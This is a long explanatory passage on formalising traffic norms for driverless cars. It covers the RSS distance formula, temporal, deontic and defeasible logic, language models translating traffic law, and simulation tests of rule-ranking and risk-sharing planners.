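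RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. It starts from five informal rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that nobody has given you, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the rule about hitting someone from behind, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling the same way in one lane. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

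d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

- d is the smallest safe gap (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car will at least manage afterwards.
- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

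The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming pessimistically that it is speeding up. The third term is the rear car's braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

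A short proof shows that this is enough. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of the proof, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and a way to turn the verified model into Python code for simulation.

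If the designers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to about 15 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed could then carry about 2,700 cars an hour, up from 1,760 with the longer gap. But harder braking is rougher on passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react. If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², it could hit the stopped car in front at about 9 m/s, or 21 mph. Whoever chooses b is deciding how much discomfort and risk is acceptable in order to reduce congestion.

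The same is true of B, since a car can't know how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. With the 10 m/s² that the German ordinance assumes, the gap in the original example grows from 25.7 metres to 28.5. With no upper limit it is almost 40 metres, because the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this wouldn't allow a normal flow of traffic, and think regulation should set the values. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lists traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications as the basis for choosing them.

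The proof also depends on how other people drive. A car with traffic on all sides can't stop other cars from swerving into it, so RSS is designed to ensure only that the car never *causes* a crash. Hasuo describes this as a contract in which each road user behaves responsibly and may assume that the others do too. Every type of driving situation needs its own safety condition, response and proof. For two cars in one lane, Hasuo can prove that the rear car avoids a collision, but can argue only informally that it behaves responsibly, because the five rules have no formal definition.

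A car that uses the formula does not need to represent the duty of care. It compares a gap with a number, so the formula is a behavioural rule, though the reasons for it are unusually well documented.

### Temporal logic

Many norms concern the order in which things happen, which a formula for distance can't express. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, chiefly "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). Let g stand for "the others have given this car right of way" and p for "this car proceeds". The RSS rule about right of way then becomes:

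□(¬g → ¬p)

In words, the car never proceeds unless the others have given it right of way. A computer can check this against a recorded trip, one moment at a time, and the formula is false if at any moment the car proceeds (p) without having been given right of way (g). *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2022) reviews three uses for such formulas in automated driving: proving in advance that a design satisfies them, monitoring a car as it drives, and generating behaviour that complies.

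Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argue that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about obligations. In temporal logic, □ means "always", and anything that is always true is true now. If □ meant "ought" instead, the same rule would imply that a car does everything it ought to do. Once the car broke a rule, its premises would contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the car should speed up.

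This matters for a car that has already crossed the line and has to work out what to do next, but not for a monitor, which only has to report the breach.

### Deontic logic

Deontic logic is formal logic for obligation, prohibition and permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a version by the philosopher John Horty that also represents time and choice. It can distinguish the claims that a car *will* change lanes, that it *can*, that it *makes sure* it does, and that it *ought* to.

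Horty's model is a tree of possible futures, each with a number for how good it is. Every action keeps some branches open and closes others. An action is optimal unless some alternative beats it whatever the other road users do. The car ought to ensure an outcome if every optimal action guarantees it.

Suppose a car is behind a slower vehicle and can either stay in its lane or pull out into the opposite one. The designers give a higher value to the futures in which it stays, because they contain no risk of a head-on crash, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the futures in which it returns to its lane are better than those in which it stays out and collides, so it now ought to return, within two time steps in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example. This second obligation follows from the values of the futures, so the designers don't need to write a separate rule for cars that have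 broken the first one.

This is a form of explicit normative reasoning, but the obligations it produces depend heavily on the numbers the designers choose. If they valued punctuality above avoiding a small risk of a head-on crash, the same logic would oblige the car to pull out. It can also produce obligations nobody intended. If all the best futures happen to keep the motor's energy use below a certain level, then by this logic the car ought to keep it there.

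Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their logic on the wording of the RSS rules and refined the analysis a year later. In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), they set aside the rules about limited visibility and avoiding accidents as too vague to formalise. A car would need those rules at a half-hidden crossing, or when a child runs into the road.

The right-of-way rule also caused trouble. If everyone obeyed it and nobody gave way, traffic would stand still, so they added that somebody must get right of way. This duty belongs to the road users as a group, so it still doesn't determine which of two cars at a narrow gap should go first. Under their first version of the prohibition itself, a car skidding forward on a wet road, unable to stop, would absurdly have had a duty to make everybody else give way to it. They replaced that version with a duty to make sure that □(¬g → ¬p) is true.

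The RSS paper also says that a car changing lanes would block traffic if it always waited for a perfect gap. In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalized this as an *obligation* not to wait for one, and wrote that a car must sometimes force its way in. In 2021 they formalized the same passage as a *permission*, so that a car may always wait. Deontic logic at least requires engineers to choose between the two. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, call this kind of problem "deontological collapse", in which the difference between what one ought to do and what one may refrain from doing can disappear when engineers translate law into instructions for a computer.

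Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also argue that RSS allows a car to help cause crashes between other people. RSS applies to a car and each of its neighbours separately, and doesn't cover collisions between two neighbours. But a car that keeps braking for no reason may make the driver behind brake too, and a third driver may then run into the second. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so a car that could refrain from facilitating the crash but doesn't is facilitating it.

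Strictly, that step applies only if the car's action *guarantees* the crash, and pointless braking usually just makes one more likely. The example is convincing without the logic, though. RSS also has a reason for considering neighbours separately. If a car had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind while braking for someone in front, its duties would conflict. RSS is consistent partly because it leaves out duties that could conflict in this way. Each neighbour only sets a limit on how much the car may accelerate, so the car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest one.

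### Defeasible logic and the slow cyclist

In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. This makes exceptions hard to express, because "no driver may cross a solid line" and "this driver may cross it" contradict each other. Defeasible logic avoids the contradiction by using defeasible rules, which stronger rules can override.

Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and others combined this with deontic logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) note that these rules contain expressions such as "clear view" and "safely overtake", which a car can hardly follow without further interpretation. *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024) describes a framework that identifies the rules and terms that need interpretation, encodes the rules, and checks a car's behaviour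 and surroundings against them. The researchers tried it in 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios, which is few for a manoeuvre with so many conditions. Their *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (2023) extends the approach from checking what a car did to deciding what it should do.

The British exception for slow cyclists shows how such an encoding works. In Britain the lines are white, and Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid one to overtake a cyclist going at 10 mph or less, if this is necessary and the road is clear. A simple version has two rules and a ranking:

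- r₁: solid line ⇒ forbidden to cross
- r₂: solid line, cyclist ahead at 10 mph or less, crossing necessary, road clear ⇒ permitted to cross
- r₂ outranks r₁

If the cyclist is travelling at 9 mph and the other conditions hold, both rules apply, r₂ overrides r₁, and the car may cross. If the cyclist is travelling at 11 mph, only r₁ applies and the car must stay behind. The logic handles the exception correctly, and an engineer could add another for horses in one line.

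The word "clear" is harder to define. The earlier figure of 120 metres of empty lane assumed that oncoming traffic was no faster than the passing car. A car passing a 10 mph cyclist at 20 mph needs 240 metres if oncoming traffic travels at 60 mph, and 300 metres if an oncoming driver is speeding at 80 mph. So the designers have to choose the highest oncoming speed to allow for, much as users of RSS have to choose how hard to assume the car in front might brake.

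"Necessary" is even harder to define. The car could always follow the bicycle to the office, so the exception is useless if "necessary" means that the passenger couldn't otherwise arrive. If it means only that the car couldn't otherwise overtake, the exception allows a pass that saves three seconds before a red light.

The encoding also doesn't cover a cyclist who speeds up from 9 to 11 mph while the car is alongside. r₂ then stops applying, r₁ forbids what the car is already doing, and neither rule requires it to return to its lane. Horty's logic could supply that missing duty. r₂ also only gives permission, so something else has to determine whether the car should use it.

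Yu and Lu attach a principle to each norm and rank the principles, so that the system can give a reason when one norm defeats another. In their example, the law would have rescuers protect a driver before a pet dog, because people come before property. If the driver is software, that reason no longer applies and the norm needs a new one. Their system is closer to explicit normative reasoning than a bare ranking of rules, since it includes the reasons. But suppose someone applied it to the cyclist, with safety as the principle behind r₁ and keeping traffic moving as the principle behind r₂. If safety ranked first, r₁ would always win and the exception would be lost, because the ranking doesn't account for how little safety is at stake when the road is clear.

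### Why traffic law resists translation

In 2017, Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, examined how far Dutch traffic law, his case study, has the features that have long made law difficult to program: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague and open-textured terms, changes in the law, and reliance on common sense. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), which cites his study, says the difficulty arises because people designed the rules for other people to read and carry out.

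Defeasible logic can represent exceptions and conflicts once somebody has found them and decided which rule takes precedence. Keeping up with changes in the law is mostly a matter of labour, which good design can reduce. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* proposes keeping the rules separate from the software that makes the decisions, so that the rules can be updated on their own. Vagueness and common sense are much harder to deal with, because the text of the law doesn't contain the information needed.

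Westhofen and others at the German Aerospace Center worked with a carmaker and a law firm to formalise German motorway rules. They report in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022) that they found more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111, since most of the others were definitions. The 111 rules required over 600 terms, about half of which they assumed a car could directly observe. Fewer than 60 of the remaining terms lacked a complete definition, but these left 38% of the 111 rules incomplete.

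One traffic rule requires drivers to "generally" keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The word allows exceptions, such as convoys and moving off in a queue, but nobody can list them all. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the rule, one to detect clear compliance and one to detect clear violation. Their violation test ignores vehicles in convoys and anything moving at 10 m/s or less, so a car outside a convoy that follows too closely at 8 m/s has neither clearly complied nor clearly broken the rule. A designer could make the car always clearly comply, but it would then sometimes drive more cautiously than the law requires.

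A precise logical rule can also fail because people understand its terms differently. A lawyer would count a tram as a vehicle, but an engineer might train the car's vision system only on vehicles with road wheels. The car would then behave badly around trams even if the formula for keeping a distance were flawless.

In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), Salem, Nolte and colleagues think that anyone who specifies a car's behaviour has to make assumptions and trade-offs. An adult about to cross just outside a marked pedestrian crossing will probably wait for the car to pass, but a child may walk out, believing they have right of way. Passengers might want the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians want it to slow down early. Salem and colleagues' method links each permitted manoeuvre to the norms and assumptions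 behind it. This helps engineers find the assumption responsible when the car does something dangerous, but it doesn't make the assumptions correct.

### Language models as translators

Translating law by hand is slow, and every amendment makes some of the work obsolete. In 2026 two teams had language models do the translation instead.

In April, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team led from Tongji University in Shanghai, published *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, and drew up 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as a T-intersection or a kind of road marking. To match tags to provisions, they used Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025. They trained a short piece of extra input for each tag and left the model itself unchanged.

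They scored the matches with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds wrong tags or misses right ones. Their method scored 0.804. The best alternative, in which the model looked up passages in an official guide to traffic scenarios, scored 0.513. Without help, the model found 96% of the right tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were right. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often added intersections and crosswalks, which usually go with traffic lights on real roads but weren't in the text. With the training, it found 95% of the right tags, and 76% of the tags it chose were right.

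Jian and colleagues then had the model derive what a car must and must not do in particular scenes. They cut 5,897 recorded scenarios into 104,608 segments and grouped the segments that had the same tags, which left 896 combinations. If the 227 tags were independent, they would allow about 2 × 10⁶⁸. This suggests that only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations occur in real traffic, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write a code. But two scenes with the same tags may still call for different behaviour, for example if no tag covers the resident by the fallen tree.

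For each combination, the system retrieved every provision whose tags were all present, and the model sorted the contents into duties and prohibitions. The team compared the results with answers it had written by hand, and the system scored 0.733 on duties and 0.772 on prohibitions. The best alternatives scored 0.364 on duties and 0.390 on prohibitions.

These are large improvements, but the scores measure shared words, not legal correctness. "Yield to vehicles from the left" and "yield to vehicles from the right" share five of their six words, so a model that confused them would still score 0.83. On a stricter measure, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, the method scored 0.592 for duties and 0.675 for prohibitions. The unaided model did well on textbook questions from driving-licence exams, which test recall of the rules, but scored only 0.234 and 0.152 on shared words when it had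 to work out which requirements applied in a scene.

The team also used its system to monitor 20 driving systems from research institutions at a national competition, on real roads with virtual traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally, including double yellow lines. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. Jian and colleagues suspect that many of these systems represent other road users as physical objects but not as people with legal priority. If so, the cars violated norms because they didn't represent them. However, the organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, and nobody tested whether adding the norms would have prevented the violations.

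In the other study, *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, published in September, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) set out to produce something stricter than lists of duties: working code in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. They worked with 20 rules from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line.

Their prompt had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, work in four stages. The model first identified who was doing what, under which conditions, and whether the rule was a duty, a prohibition or a permission. It then described the scene, including the rule's unstated assumptions, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. Next, it turned all this into logical conditions, and finally it wrote out the code with a short explanation. For the rule against overtaking across the line, the resulting code prohibits only overtaking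 that uses the oncoming lane, so a car may still pass a cyclist if it can do so within its own lane.

The method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly, compared with 12 for direct translation and 11 for translation from a simplified form of English. It correctly translated four rules that direct translation got wrong and got one wrong that direct translation got right, so its advantage depends on very few cases. All three methods mistranslated the rule that a driver must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Their translations did not connect the narrow lane to the prohibition, a connection a driverless car would need when it is behind a cyclist.

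A car may be unable to use even a correct translation. One of the 20 rules allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", and a faithful translation has to leave "exceptional" as open as the court did. Zin and colleagues found that the model produced terms such as "safe_distance" without a number. Because Prolog has no built-in operators for time, the model also tended to turn instructions like "stop until the light turns green" into flat prohibitions. It didn't consistently rank conflicting norms either. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can extract a number from a law that doesn't contain one.

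### Checking rules against each other

Even if every translation were correct, the rules might still conflict. The 310 Chinese provisions form 47,895 pairs. A lawyer who spent a minute on each pair would need about 800 hours, whereas a computer could check them quickly once they were in logical form. It would find conflicts like the one between two of the German court rules. The first bans cargo from sticking out over a solid centre line, while the second allows this if the cargo is properly stowed and would otherwise endanger traffic on the right. Someone would then have to recognise the second as an exception to the first.

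But checking pairs misses conflicts that arise only among three duties. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist in a narrow lane, with a bus behind the car. The car has duties not to cross the solid line, to give the cyclist room, and not to hold up the bus. It can fulfil any two of these, but not all three. Following the cyclist satisfies the first two, crossing the line satisfies the last two, and squeezing past satisfies the first and the last. A computer can also search the nearly five million groups of three among 310 provisions, but people still have to decide which duty gives way, for instance by ranking the norms in a "rulebook" for the planner.

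## Simulation tests of planners that rank rules or share out risk

Ranking norms settles a conflict only if the planner can measure how badly each available path breaks each norm. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how they did this for the cars of nuTonomy, a driverless-car company that belonged to the parts maker Aptiv. Other researchers have the planner use a formula to share out risk among road users instead of ranking norms. Nearly all the evidence about both kinds of planner comes from simulation.

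### Rules as scores

A rulebook consists of rules and an order of priority among them. Each rule is a function that scores every possible course of events, including what everyone else on the road does. A score of zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations.

Censi and colleagues prefer to score how badly a car breaks a rule. Scoring only whether it broke the rule would be as crude as a hard limit. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. By the second measure, ten seconds at up to 50 km/h would score 50, and ten seconds at up to 65 km/h would score 200. For hitting a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can. They don't rule out any outcome entirely, because the car must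 sometimes choose among outcomes that are all bad.

In a rulebook, one rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or a pair can be unranked. This kind of ordering is called a *pre-order*. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly.

This definition leaves some pairs of paths unranked too. Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane. Getting past it has the highest priority, and keeping the path short has the lowest. Keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in the lane rank between these, with no order between them. The car can squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Each path does worse than the other on one of the two middle rules, and the rule above them favours neither path because both get past the obstacle. So neither path is at least as good as the other.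 They aren't tied, since a tie requires equal scores on every rule.

Censi and colleagues consider these gaps useful because a regulator can set the priorities that matter and leave the others to manufacturers. But the car has to take one path or the other, so a developer has to add the missing priority before the car drives.

### Ranking the cyclist, the line and the delay

Suppose the car behind the cyclist has four rules, ranked in this order: avoid collisions, leave the cyclist enough room, stay behind the double yellow line, and make progress. The cyclist is doing 10 mph, the car would otherwise do 20, and the opposite lane is visibly empty for half a kilometre. The car has three available paths, none of which leads to a collision.

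| Path | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist to the office | 0 | 0 | 1,200 seconds |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.7 metres | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 7 seconds | 0 |

The planner compares the paths one rule at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past the cyclist, and the line rule eliminates crossing the line. Only following is left, so the planner never compares delays. Because the ranking is strict and progress comes last, the car would stay behind the cyclist however long the delay.

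Designers could reorder the rules. With collisions fixed at the top, the other three rules have six possible orders. Each path breaks exactly one of these three, so the car breaks whichever rule comes last. It follows the cyclist under two of the orders, squeezes past under two and crosses the line under two. Ranking progress above the rule against crossing the line gets the car to the office on time, but it would also make the car cross the line to save half a second behind a cyclist who is about to turn off.

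The designers could avoid that with a threshold, by splitting the progress rule into "don't lose more than two minutes", which would outrank the rule about the line, and "don't lose time", which would stay at the bottom. A car would then wait behind a cyclist who turned off after three minutes, since it would lose only 90 seconds, but it would pass a cyclist who was riding the whole route.

The other option is to weight the rules. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 penalty point, crossing the line adds 50, and each metre of missing clearance adds 100. Following the cyclist then scores 1,200 points, squeezing past scores 70 and crossing scores 50, so the car crosses. If the cyclist is going to turn off in a minute, following scores only 30, so the car waits. This is closer to what a sensible driver does than any of the six rankings. But if an engineer cuts the clearance penalty from 100 points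 a metre to 60, squeezing past scores 42, and in the first case the car will do that even if nobody decided that it should.

Thresholds and weights both fail if the planner plans only eight seconds ahead. In eight seconds behind the bicycle, the car loses four seconds, which is far below the two-minute threshold and carries a penalty far below 50 points. The comparison gives the same result eight seconds later. The planner needs a forecast of the whole delay or a running total of the time already lost. With a running total and a two-minute limit, it would follow the cyclist for four minutes and then pass.

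### Constraints and costs

Choosing between a ranking and a set of weights resembles choosing between what control engineers call constraints, which are hard limits, and costs, which are terms in a cost function. Constraints resemble deontological ethics, which forbids some acts whatever their results, and costs resemble consequentialist ethics, which weighs results against each other.

Imitating a constraint with an enormous penalty, such as a million points for hitting someone, can make the optimisation unstable and produce abrupt or extreme steering, because the penalties then differ by many orders of magnitude. But the more real constraints a car has, the more often it meets a situation in which no path satisfies them all. The usual remedy is to turn the constraints into very high penalties when that happens, with the highest on the most important ones, and have the planner choose the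 path with the lowest total penalty.

This remedy doesn't help the car behind the cyclist. Following the bicycle violates no constraint, so the line stays an absolute barrier for the whole trip. The car can pass only if the planner treats crossing the line as an ordinary cost from the start.

A planner can reasonably treat avoiding collisions as a constraint and traffic law as a cost. Human drivers already treat much of traffic law this way, for instance when they cross a double line to get round a double-parked car. A car that treats both edges of its lane as constraints stops at an obstacle and blocks the traffic behind it, whereas one that treats them as costs can go round through the empty lane or along the shoulder. The planner can also rank the collision constraints, with pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. To apply this ranking, the car only has to recognise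 what kind of thing is in front of it, not estimate injuries.

Wright, who held that only public institutions may settle disputes about people's rights, would object that the split lets a company decide how many seconds of delay a legal prohibition is worth, which it has no standing to do.

### What happened when the ranked planners ran

Censi and colleagues ran their planner for a Renault Zoe research car that drove on the left. In one test, they simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it was bound to hit one of them.

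When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those someone else caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. On those figures, the car would have been travelling at roughly 4 m/s (9 mph) on impact. The planner chose a harder crash to keep the car blameless, and Censi and colleagues say this ranking captures the idea behind RSS. The dilemma was partly artificial, because a car that could brake at 8 m/s² would have stopped in under 6 metres.

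In another test, the car overtook a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary when clearance was ranked first, and stayed in its lane but passed too close when lane keeping was ranked first. This confirms that the planner follows its ranking, but not that either ranking is right.

The company's production software had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. That number is manageable, but covering every written rule does not mean covering every situation. The priorities are harder to settle than the rules. Censi and colleagues regard only the top priority, human safety, as beyond discussion. If there are 12 groups, the other 11 can be ordered in nearly 40 million ways. The researchers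 want national regulations to fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a controller on this scheme. It first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes the rules from the lowest rank upwards until it finds a path, and the car breaks them as little as possible. Every rule must be ranked against every other, though rules can share a rank. Of the eight rules, keeping clear of pedestrians came first and driving above a minimum speed came last, with staying in the lane and driving smoothly tied just above it. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

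The researchers tested the controller in three scenes with parked cars, a moving car and pedestrians. In the simplest, no path satisfied all eight rules, so the controller slowed down, breaking the minimum-speed rule by 0.539. The software rejected a path that the researchers had drawn by hand because it broke the same rule by 0.682. In a busier scene, the controller again slowed down, breaking the minimum-speed rule by 0.646. Leaving its lane slightly would have reduced that figure to 0.111 but broken the lane rule by 0.124. The slower path ranked higher because it broke only the lowest-ranked rule.

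In the last scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car, and the controller stopped behind it. This broke only the minimum-speed rule, so the ranking was fully satisfied under Xiao and colleagues' definition. They remarked that stopping "might not be a desirable behavior", relaxed the lane rule by hand, and got a path round the car with a lane score of 0.058. The test is a published example of the cyclist problem, since following the ranking left the car waiting until people intervened.

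The same scene shows how strict a ranking is. Another hand-drawn path went slightly too close to the moving car and scored 0.01 for clearance. The software rejected it in favour of one that kept clear but drove so slowly that it scored 0.742 for minimum speed. The two scores have no common unit, but few passengers would accept going that slowly to avoid such a small clearance fault. Xiao and colleagues recognised that their test would fail too many paths for small faults, and suggested adding a "provisional pass". They used only three scenes, all of their own design, so they couldn't say how often a ranked planner gets stuck.

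### Dividing risk among road users

A planner can also weigh the risk each path poses to each person. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define someone's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the speeds and masses involved, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle hit. They fitted the harm estimates to American crash records, with separate models for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

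Much of the difference in harm comes from mass. If a 2,000 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s.

The planner generates many paths and sets aside any that exceed a *maximum acceptable risk*, unless nothing else is left. In one of their illustrations, overtaking a cyclist exceeds this limit, so the car stays behind. It then scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and progress. If no acceptable path exists, only risk counts. With simpler symbols than theirs, the score for risk is:

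J = w₁A + w₂E + w₃M − w₁D

- A is the average risk over all road users.
- E is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- D is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights.

Suppose the car has two paths past the cyclist. The first puts a risk of 6 on the cyclist and 1 on the passenger, and the second puts 4 on each. A planner that minimises total risk takes the first path, because 7 is less than 8. A planner that protects the worst-off takes the second, because nobody bears a risk of 6. A planner that equalises risk also takes the second, but equality is a poor guide by itself, since that planner would also choose a path that put 9 on each over the first path.

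A planner can combine the principles by adding the average, the difference and the highest risk with equal weights. The path with risks of 6 and 1 then scores 3.5 + 5 + 6 = 14.5, and the path with 4 and 4 scores 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The average would need more than 14 times the weight of each other term for the first path to score lower.

(This example uses risk throughout, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues measure the worst case by harm alone. Their version can go badly wrong if it gets too much weight. It prefers a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of 0.5 to a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9, though the expected harm is more than 5,000 times as great.)

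The discount for responsibility needs the most care. Geisslinger and colleagues never let it remove all of a person's risk from the sum, because the car would then give no weight to that person's safety. But the formula in their preprint averages the total risk over road users while only summing the discount. Taken literally, that would give the car a reason to endanger anyone whose responsibility exceeded one divided by the number of road users. Averaging the discount as well removes the problem. A harder problem is that the car has to judge responsibility from very little information. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a careless pedestrian and one running for their life may look the same.

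They ran the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Some came from recorded traffic in America, Europe and China, and others were hand-made emergencies. They gave the principles equal weights and left responsibility out. For comparison, they also ran a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk.

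Most of the risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone, compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, or slightly more, but clearly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The simulated crashes were less encouraging, with total harm to pedestrians and cyclists about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in their risk model. Both explanations are plausible, but the planner's clearest success was on a measure it had been designed to reduce.

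### Risk from the other person's side

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates everybody's risk from what the car knows. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this leaves out what other road users know. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may know that the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report a published criticism that some of Geisslinger and colleagues' principles can directly conflict, as minimising total risk and protecting the worst-off person do in the choice between the two paths past the cyclist.

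For each pair of road users, their planner estimates the risk to the car from the car's perspective and the risk to the other person from that person's perspective. An *egoistic* planner minimises only the car's risk, an *altruistic* one only other people's, and a *collective* one the average of the two. They used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest on merging lanes and an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others, assuming in turn that other people found the car easy, moderately hard or very hard to predict.

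Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner cut the estimated risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the estimated risk to the car itself by 7.5% to 8.7%. At T-junctions, it travelled only about 1% less far in the same time.

The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people safer than the collective planner did. Always putting others first would therefore be a bad rule, at least by this measure.

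The car drove differently depending on how well other drivers were assumed to predict it. In one merging scene, it took a narrow gap when they could predict it well and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues call this "a form of self-reflection". That is generous, since they set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand and assumed that those drivers' best guess was always the path the car had planned. But the method does account for the danger of surprising people, which a rule about distance alone would not.

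### Claims of different strength

The formulas for total and average risk count a unit of risk the same whoever bears it, but *Ethical Valence Theory* allows it to count differently for different people. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that everyone near the car has a claim on how it behaves. A person's claim is stronger if they would be hurt more badly. Each person also has a *valence*, a weight for other things that people think should matter, such as being a child or having no protection. A *profile* is the procedure that turns claims and valences into a choice.

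A utilitarian profile multiplies each person's expected harm by their valence and picks the path with the smaller total. If both valences are 1, it picks the path with a harm of 6 to the cyclist and 1 to the passenger over the path with 4 to each. If the cyclist's valence is above 1.5, it picks the second path instead. At a valence of 2, for example, the totals are 13 and 12. A "risk-averse altruist" profile protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passenger in severe danger. If that person is the cyclist, it would choose the second path if a risk of 4 to the passenger was tolerable, and otherwise the first.

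Evans and colleagues also describe an egalitarian profile, which penalises unequal harm, and a contractarian one, based on John Rawls's theory of justice. The contractarian profile reduces the expected harm to whoever faces the most, while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. The car must follow the traffic code even when every option leads to a collision, and must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. It may never drive onto the pavement, for example.

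In ordinary driving, valences affect how much room the car leaves. The planner penalizes closeness more heavily when a cyclist has a high valence, so the car slows down or moves over. The car therefore applies the theory far more often in ordinary driving than in emergencies.

The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because Evans and colleagues allow valences to reflect age groups and genders, which the German ethics commission forbade as grounds for choosing between victims. They want the weights to be guided by studies of what the public finds acceptable. Their chapter gives formulas but no simulation results, so it doesn't show whether the profiles would make much difference on an ordinary trip.

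### Traffic that doesn't react

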